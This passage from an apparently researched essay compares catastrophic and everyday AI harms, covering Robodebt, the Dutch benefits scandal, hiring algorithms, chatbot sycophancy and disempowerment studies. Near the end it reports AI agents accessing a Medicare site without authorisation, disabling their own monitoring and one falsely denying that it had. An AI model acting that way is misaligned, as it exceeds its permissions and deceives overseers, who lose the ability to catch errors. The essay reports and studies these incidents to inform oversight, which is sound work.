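Catastrophic misuse depends mainly on capability. A courteous, honest and unbiased model with expert knowledge of virology could help a terrorist who got past its refusals, while a racist chatbot that knows little biology could not, even if it were willing. Tendencies also matter, because refusal is one. But people can train refusal away, as Betley and colleagues did with their obedient controls, and then the only limit left inside the model is its knowledge. Good behaviour in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the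 danger from misuse, which gives OpenAI good reason to set its thresholds by capability.

Loss of control would require an AI system to have both a tendency to resist correction and enough skill to succeed. Everyday discrimination requires very little capability, since even a crude statistical model can produce unfair loan refusals. So if a shared "bad character" exists, it links everyday harms much more closely to loss of control than to engineered pandemics.

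### Whether one safeguard helps with both

Safeguards that limit capability probably do little about bias. Removing papers on dangerous pathogens from a model's training data, or adding a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, does not affect how the model ranks job applicants with foreign names. Correcting those rankings would also leave the model's knowledge of pathogens intact. These claims are inferred from what the safeguards act on, and none of the experiments above tested them. An overly broad filter might still have side effects, such as refusing a nurse's question about an infection.

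Safeguards that change a model's tendencies seem to carry over better between kinds of harm. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and made it less honest. Adjusting the fine-tuned model's internal activity towards honesty made it more honest than the original model. This remedy for dishonesty, an everyday harm, also reduced the broader problem of misaligned answers to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method.

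Good behaviour learned in training can spread to other areas, just as bad behaviour can. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered. In the earlier OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on a small amount of correct health advice. Only 0.5% of its answers were then misaligned, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code.

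Such quick repairs may also be less reliable than they look. Rao and colleagues at first saw a misaligned model recover after about 40 good examples, then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that common repairs can hide the problem, so that a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when something in the context triggers it.

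Prevention may be easier than repair, though researchers disagree. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid misalignment in five of seven cases by stopping training early, once the model had learned at least 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from their own training runs that early stopping was unlikely to be a simple fix.

### From a hostile answer to a catastrophe

A chatbot's statement that AI should rule the world is weak evidence that it would try to bring this about. It may be continuing the kind of story in which machines say such things. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, while a takeover would require a system to pursue one aim through many steps, hide its plans from its operators and overcome people who tried to stop it. The tests don't measure whether a model can do these things, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge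 that the results may not predict a model's ability to do harm in practice. Agents already in use have sometimes taken harmful actions, but that is separate evidence and doesn't show that a model which gives hostile answers plans to act on them.

The tests can also miss danger. In Domingues and colleagues' averages, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions but became noticeably more discriminatory. A developer who checked only for talk of AI rule would have judged these models safe.

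## Case histories of automated decisions at scale

Benefit offices, hospitals and employers used much simpler systems to make decisions about very large numbers of people long before chatbots existed. Inquiries and researchers have since worked out how several of these systems went wrong and how long the errors lasted. Those durations are some evidence about the repair rate that had to be assumed in the models of collapse.

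### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person's entitlement depended on her income each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The welfare department's computer system divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as her income for every fortnight.

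Averaging annual income across fortnights works for someone on a steady wage but gives the wrong result for many casual workers. Suppose a woman claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while out of work, then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the system would assume she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and would calculate a debt. To disprove it, she might have to find payslips several years old.

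Robodebt did not use machine learning. The royal commission that investigated the scheme, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, found that it ran on rigid coded rules that only people could change. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said it was not technically an AI system. A more sophisticated program for estimating fortnightly incomes would probably have been just as unlawful, because the law required officials to use people's actual earnings.

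Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The average claim was about A$4,100, a large sum for someone who had recently lived on benefits. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. The commission found that Robodebt had resulted in at least three known suicides and was confident there had been other such tragedies, RNZ (2023) reported.

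The public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019. Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against the method as early as 2017. The department accepted those rulings in the individual cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the commission's report, quotes the commission's head, Catherine Holmes, who found it disheartening that none of four oversight bodies, including the tribunal and the ombudsman, had hindered the scheme.

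Redress took longer still. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised in June 2020, and the government cancelled the debts and settled a class action. Evidence from the royal commission later led the courts to set that settlement aside. In June 2026, Beach (2026) approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The broadcaster SBS reported that about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, which averages roughly A$3,800 each. Officials had promoted Robodebt as a way to save billions (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*), but it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

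### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their childcare benefit, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Many had made only a minor error, such as sending in a document late.

Machine learning played a limited part. From 2013 the office used a model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes. It gave each application a risk score, and staff examined the riskiest. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator, and called this discriminatory. But the model was used only to select applications for checking, and officials then decided what a parent owed. For years they applied an all-or-nothing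 rule, under which a parent who couldn't account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the benefit for the whole year. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used.

The harsh rule probably did more damage than the model. Parents who came under suspicion in other ways would still have faced ruin without the model, but without the rule a biased check would have meant only some paperwork and perhaps a small repayment for most parents. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), the Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 inquiry report, likewise traced much of the misery to bad choices by politicians and officials in designing and carrying out the law.

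DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother named Gerda, whom the office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. Her family's penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took her two daughters into care. The article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while another DutchNews article from the same month gives the number as over 1,600. Neither count separates children removed because of the debts from those whom courts would have removed anyway. Of 722 families who had asked for help, 30 had received extended visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children were back home.

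The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so parents who went to court often lost there too. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented injustice* in December 2020, and the scandal brought down Mark Rutte's third cabinet the following month (DutchNews, 2023). Rutte's party then won the March election, and he led the next government. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second inquiry, said when presenting its findings that the damage could not always be repaired, and that some victims' trust in the state could not be restored.

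### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Unlike Robodebt's victims, who received a letter, patients whom a biased hospital algorithm passes over may never find out. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial model that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. They compared its scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital.

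The model used insurance records, with no information about race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated high predicted cost as a sign of high need. But Black patients generally received less care than white patients with the same illnesses, so their care cost less and the model gave them lower scores. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the model had ranked equally sick patients equally, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

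Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer to predict a mixture of illness and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. This is the most encouraging of the cases because a comparatively easy technical change removed most of the problem without a court case or an inquiry, though it depended on outsiders getting access to the records. Industry estimates at the time suggested that hospitals and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. Nobody knows how many patients became sicker or died because a biased score kept them out of a programme.

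### When many institutions use one model

The Australian and Dutch agencies were monopolies, so a person they misjudged could not go to another agency. A rejected job applicant can usually try elsewhere, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same software. If ten employers each reject half of all applicants and decide independently, the probability that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If they share one model that scores her the same way each time, the probability is 1 in 2. Each employer still rejects half its applicants, so an auditor who looked at only one of them would see nothing unusual.

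*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) called this pattern outcome homogenisation, and used hiring as its main example. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for it in about four million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics used machine learning to find applicants whose play resembled that of a group of at least 50 people already doing the job. It kept the results for 330 days, so a poor performance could count against an applicant for that long.

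Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. On average, the models gave negative recommendations to 41.8% of applicants. If the recommendations had been independent across positions, only about 1 in 6,000 people would have received ten negative ones. That comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They found that repeated rejection was about as common as chance predicted in an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms.

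Bommasani and colleagues had 495 models score a sample of 939 applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52 of the models. But people would have needed to apply 25 times, instead of 10, to bring the risk of failing every time below 0.1%. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so some of those who failed repeatedly may have been poor candidates for the jobs.

Combining data from many employers also hid racial disparities. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% from white people, which is within the American guideline that a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found that 10.6% fell short of the guideline for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model.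 Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

Buying models from different companies doesn't necessarily make decisions independent. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten language models from ten developers choose between pairs of invented job candidates. All ten rejected a given candidate 17.3% of the time, compared with 5.6% for versions of the models without their final stages of training. Because each choice was between two candidates, the rate would be about 0.1% if the models chose independently and 50% if they always agreed. Much of the agreement seems to have come from the models getting better at judging skills and qualifications, which is what employers want. But the models also became less likely to choose older applicants, and the rate of rejection by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic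 groups. Using different models still helps somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that many more applicants were completely excluded when all firms in a simulation used one model than when they used different ones.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) offers the best reply to these worries. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be without work whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. When the first firm hires its top-ranked candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's top choice, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination than many different ones.

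This argument answers the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but it does not settle who would be unemployed. If the same people miss out every year, ten people could suffer long-term unemployment instead of a hundred each having an occasional bad year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would happen, because a decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work. But repeated rejection can keep a person from getting recent work. Their argument also depends on a fixed number of jobs, whereas the number of false debts is not fixed, and each one that Robodebt issued left an additional person worse off.

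### The Workday lawsuit

A case before an American court may establish whether one company's software has treated job applicants unfairly across many employers. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, says he made more than 100 applications through the platform of Workday, a maker of personnel software, and that every one failed (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025, *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*). He alleges that Workday's AI tools disadvantage older applicants. In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed others to join his age claim, and in June 2026 it refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

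More than 15,000 people have joined a class action over Workday's AI hiring features. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that employers make the decisions, that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those who joined, and that two companies built the three disputed features using different data. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on such a feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

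These are one side's arguments, and the court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday is right, thousands of similar rejections may have no common cause, since most applications for most jobs fail anyway. Mobley's hundred rejections suggest something is wrong only if a similar applicant under 40 would have done better. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged doesn't include it. A shared system can therefore affect many people who cannot prove that it did.

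### Catastrophes, or grave wrongs with limits

The table judges the four main cases by severity, reach, reversibility and suddenness. The Workday row assumes that the allegations are true.

| Case | Severity | Reach | Reversibility | Suddenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | False debts, at least three suicides | About 433,000 people | Money can be returned; lives can't | Grew within months, lasted over four years |
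| Dutch childcare benefits | Ruinous debts, children in care | Tens of thousands of parents | Partial; few children had returned home by 2024 | Built up over about 15 years |
| Health algorithm | Missed care, effects unmeasured | Similar tools scored about 200 million people a year | Model fixable, missed care often not | Gradual and unnoticed |
| Workday (alleged) | Lost chances of work | Unknown; over 15,000 have joined | Later jobs possible, lost years not | Gradual |

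At least the first two cases can be read as catastrophes for the people they affected. A mother whose son killed himself over a false debt has suffered a loss as complete as any in an engineered pandemic. State compensation can't give back the years that a child spent growing up in care. If thresholds count only harm to humanity or to a whole economy, such losses qualify as minor because most other people escaped them.

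On the other reading, these were grave wrongs, but they had limits. Both governments eventually stopped, admitted fault and paid compensation, and Australians and the Dutch could still vote, sue and hold inquiries. None of the four comes close to a catastrophe if the test is whether society as a whole can recover. The two readings differ more over whose recovery counts than over the facts. The second is more useful for comparing these harms with extinction or permanent dictatorship, though it would be a poor guide to what the victims deserve.

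The cases weaken one argument for treating everyday harms differently, that people can manage them by trial and error. The Australian government had plenty of evidence of error in Robodebt by the end of 2016 but took almost three more years to act on it. Trial and error did end the scheme, but hundreds of thousands of people lived with the mistake in the meantime. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body to audit them. These measures would do nothing about a pathogen, but they might help people notice when officials have given a machine too much authority.

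These few cases are well known because the systems failed badly, so they can't show how often automated decisions go wrong or whether human officials would have made fewer mistakes. The Dutch officials who applied the all-or-nothing rule by hand give some reason to doubt that people would have done better. The cases may also make errors look easier to correct than they are. Australia and the Netherlands have independent courts, a free press and parliaments that can force officials to testify, and a country without these institutions might never discover a similar error. Neither scandal led to a wider collapse, so they are not evidence that harms of this kind grow into one.

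Several Australian oversight bodies failed to stop Robodebt even though they shared no software. If courts, auditors and journalists came to depend on the same AI systems as the agencies they check, they could all miss the same error, and a mistake like Robodebt could last much longer.

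## Observation of chatbots and agents in use

Robodebt left letters and tribunal rulings that a royal commission could examine, but usually only the user and the company can read conversations with a chatbot. Most evidence about how chatbots affect people in ordinary use therefore comes from the companies that sell them.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and two other researchers looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the original theory of gradual disempowerment.

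They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might falsely convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into putting the economy above wildlife when those aren't her real priorities. Or she might be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, which might then misstate her position. Losing a skill doesn't count on its own, so someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

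A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. For beliefs, they rated it mild if the chatbot didn't correct a mistaken statistic, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or gave made-up information. For values, they rated it severe if the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and for actions, if the user handed over decisions in many parts of life.

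The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest. In a validation check, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This test is lenient because a model that rated every moderate case as severe could still pass it.

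The table gives the rates for severe potential, rounded as in Anthropic's *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, and for signs that a distortion had actually happened. These signs included users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them.

| Distortion of | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
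| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of distorted action were slightly more common than severe potential for distorted action because the researchers also looked for these signs in moderate cases. The figures in the last column are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

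Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with something the user already suspected than by inventing things, which it rarely did. The user built on its agreement, and the belief became more elaborate as the conversation went on. Some users came to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it because the message didn't sound like them.

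Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, it appeared in fewer than 1%. The study is therefore better evidence about epistemic degradation than about gradual disempowerment, which is supposed to happen as AI takes over paid work. A programmer who lets Claude write all her code may understand her situation and be doing what she wants. She would count as empowered in the study, even though she is the kind of worker who would lose influence if the theory is right. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen whether or not the kind of disempowerment they measured is common.

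### From a rare event to a common one

The rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs, 0.076%, sounds negligible. But if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues suppose, the number of such conversations is

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 a day

or almost 28 million a year.

This product is a number of conversations, and the number of people affected could be very different. Suppose that 100 million people each have one conversation a day. If everyone runs the same risk, about 24 million of them will have at least one severe conversation within a year. At the other extreme, the same 76,000 people have one every day and nobody else has any. The first case would be an occasional problem across a large population, which a general improvement to the model might reduce, while the second would be a grave problem for a small group who may need a doctor. The study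 can't show which case is closer to the truth, because it analyzed each conversation in isolation.

The calculation also assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, though Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies. And it doesn't show how many users would have ended up with the same belief without a chatbot. A man who suspects his colleagues of stalking him might have found people on an internet forum who agreed with him, or a friend might have talked him out of it. Finding out would require comparing users with similar people who didn't use a chatbot, which the study didn't do.

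A large total of individual harms is also not the same as damage on the scale of a society. Small shifts in votes can decide an election because the persuaded voters all move the same way. The beliefs in this study have no common direction. One user is convinced that the police are watching him, and another that she is a prophet. Even if every severe conversation produced a delusion, 76,000 unrelated delusions a day would be unlikely to swing an election. They could still overburden the families, doctors and courts that have to deal with them, and people who trust a chatbot over anyone who contradicts them are harder to correct.

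### Flattery, ratings and a withdrawn update

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase took several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. People also talked more about personal subjects, and the share rose within those subjects too.

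The trend could partly reflect which conversations people choose to rate. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 worrying ones and 500 complaints about basic errors. If a better model eliminates 400 of the complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to 8.3% (50 of 600), although the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They did so even when they had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values. The pattern fits the experiments in which people preferred a flattering chatbot, and it is a problem for any developer that uses ratings to train its models.

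OpenAI had run into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In a trial before the release, the few users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

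OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and the company admitted that it had reviewed a model's general behaviour less formally than the risks it tracked. It promised to let problems of behaviour and personality block future releases. In this case the less formal review failed to stop an everyday harm, though keeping a separate process for the gravest risks doesn't have to weaken other checks.

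Training on human preferences doesn't always have this result. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use to predict the answers people will like, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They had Claude write 32 answers to each prompt and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers changed little, so this preference model neither pushed Claude towards creating dependence nor discouraged it.

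OpenAI corrected its mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday. Australian officials kept Robodebt's averaging for more than four years. A company can restore an old version of a model more easily than a government can refund hundreds of thousands of people, and the change in ChatGPT was abrupt enough for users to notice. If a chatbot became slightly more flattering every month, users would have no clear earlier version to compare it with. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first notice about the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which might help with slower changes if the company can measure it.

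### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these rates came to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Adding the three figures would count some users more than once, because the groups overlap.

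When an event is this rare, even a very accurate classifier can give a misleading estimate. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the true rate were half that, a classifier that caught every real case but wrongly flagged 1 in 20,000 ordinary messages would produce the same figure. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

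The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People had psychoses and suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some of these users may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in trouble. A telephone company with 800 million customers would also carry many calls from people in crisis. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how often similar people reach the same state without it, and whether they recover more or less often than ChatGPT users do.

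The numbers do show how many vulnerable people one company can affect at once. OpenAI revised its model with help from more than 170 clinicians and estimated that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. When clinicians compared answers in difficult cases, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o had given, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These results measure the quality of the answers, not what happened to the users afterwards. But if the improvement is real, one update brought it to over a million people at risk within a week, and a bad update could reach them just as fast.

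### What the states allege

Lawsuits may eventually bring out evidence that companies have kept private. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states mainly allege that the company told people, particularly parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and they accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

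Florida sued over similar concerns in June, and Texas had filed its own suit by 25 October, according to Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026). These suits are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the eight states coordinated their cases and used the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Their claims are also allegations, and people tend to sue over the worst cases, so complaints are little help in judging how common a harm is.

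Florida's complaint includes some broader evidence about epistemic degradation. According to the trade publication PPC Land, it cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. It also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret because "yes" is often the right answer, for instance when someone asks whether a recipe will work without eggs. The error rate is more worrying, but it measures what chatbots say, not what readers came to believe or whether they would otherwise have read anything more accurate.

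The states do not sharply separate everyday harm from loss of control. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October complaints also cover "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Six of the eight states had also joined a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), demanding that OpenAI halt the tests behind a hacking incident until it could show that it had them under control. Part of the reason may be that a state can sue over a false promise of safety whatever kind of harm follows, so its lawyers do not need to decide whether an agent's break-in belongs with suicides or with catastrophes.

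### Agents that went too far

An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines during a test run gained unauthorised access to a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had accessed customers' personal details (Mitchell, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

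ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in October involving the systems OpenAI uses to watch its own agents. One agent was making a repair when it switched off automatic alerts to the security team, because it applied an earlier, unrelated instruction not to send messages. The other was moving a program and removed its monitoring so that the result would match an existing version. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

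The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation yet and had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

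An experiment could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could give agents many tasks in which some component gets in the way, and vary whether that component is a safety monitor or something unimportant, such as a page-visit counter. An overzealous agent should remove both about equally often. If agents removed the monitor more often, or lied about it more often, that would suggest they were trying to avoid being watched. OpenAI says it is developing its own tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

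### Small failures or early losses of control

The Medicare and monitoring cases did little damage. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not count the monitoring cases among its most severe. The agents also seem to have been trying to finish ordinary work, without the hostility that models showed after fine-tuning on insecure code. People found out what had happened and could respond, so none of these cases was the lasting loss of control that counts as a catastrophe.

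The conduct, however, is what safety researchers have feared for decades, an AI system getting round restrictions because they stand between it and its goal. When OpenAI disclosed similar behaviour, Mowshowitz called it the most classic failure of alignment. California's law on catastrophic risk lists AI conduct that lacks meaningful human oversight and amounts to a cyberattack, and the Medicare breach might well fit that description. But the breach came nowhere near the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so it was perhaps the right kind of event on far too small a scale to count as catastrophic.

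These incidents were both everyday failures and brief, partial losses of control, and they are the best evidence from real use that the two kinds of problem can have the same cause. A capable agent that tries to get around obstacles will sometimes annoy a programmer and sometimes break into a government website, depending on the obstacle. ABC News notes that earlier in 2026 OpenAI's models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone directing them to. But the Medicare and monitoring agents got past safeguards only during single tasks, which is far short of a takeover.

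The monitoring cases are more worrying than their damage suggests, because they reduced people's ability to notice the next mistake. Similarly, a builder who disconnects a smoke alarm because dust keeps setting it off causes harm only if a fire starts before someone reconnects it. In the toy model of resilience, most everyday errors add damage without changing the rate of repair, but an agent that switches off its monitor lowers that rate. If agents did this often, even without hostile intent, ordinary errors would last longer and a serious one would be harder to catch. It would therefore be a mistake to sort agents' failures only by the damage each has done so far.

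How often agents do this is unknown. Accounts of incidents don't include the number of tasks agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate like the one Sharma and colleagues calculated for conversations. A company that searches carefully for incidents and publishes them will also look worse than one that does neither. An agent that disables a monitor may also remove the evidence that it did so.

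Outsiders often depend on companies to tell them that an incident has happened. The Australian government didn't hear about the June breach until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays and worries in Canberra. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. Faster reporting would help with both minor and serious breaches, but only if the company's own monitoring was still switched on.

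## Surveys of the public and of experts

Voters' worries partly determine whether a government sets up an AI regulator, as Australia plans to. Surveys can measure those worries, but not whether they are justified. They also provide evidence on two disputed questions, whether the people who worry about catastrophic harms are different from those who worry about everyday ones, and whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

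### Who worries about what

A study by the website Clearer Thinking suggests that people who worry more about superintelligence also tend to worry more about discrimination, rather than the two concerns belonging to rival camps. In October 2025 its researchers asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 concerns about AI, including discrimination, low-quality content, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Travis M., in *Study Report*, found a positive correlation between every pair of concerns, with an average of 0.48 out of a possible 1.

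A single factor also accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Travis M. presents this as further evidence that people have a general level of concern about AI, but it follows almost automatically from the correlations. If 16 answers all correlate with one another at 0.48, the main factor accounts for (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 51% of the variation, whatever the questions are about.

Some people may worry more than others about everything. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 respondents to a national American survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group, 43%, were "Concerned Pragmatists", and 29% were in "Extreme Alarm". Groups that worried more about AI also considered local problems such as speeding and impaired driving more serious. Because worries about such different dangers rise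 together, a correlation between two worries is weak evidence that the harms themselves are related.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that answers about existential risks and answers about immediate ones formed two distinct factors. This is compatible with the Clearer Thinking result because distinct factors can still be correlated, just as pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in languages, although the two are separate subjects.

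People's rankings don't follow the division between catastrophic and everyday harms very closely. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most in the Clearer Thinking study. Handing more and more control to AI systems, which is close to gradual disempowerment, came seventh. Discrimination came tenth and superintelligence thirteenth, just above low-quality content. But below the top few, the differences were mostly too small for the order to mean much.

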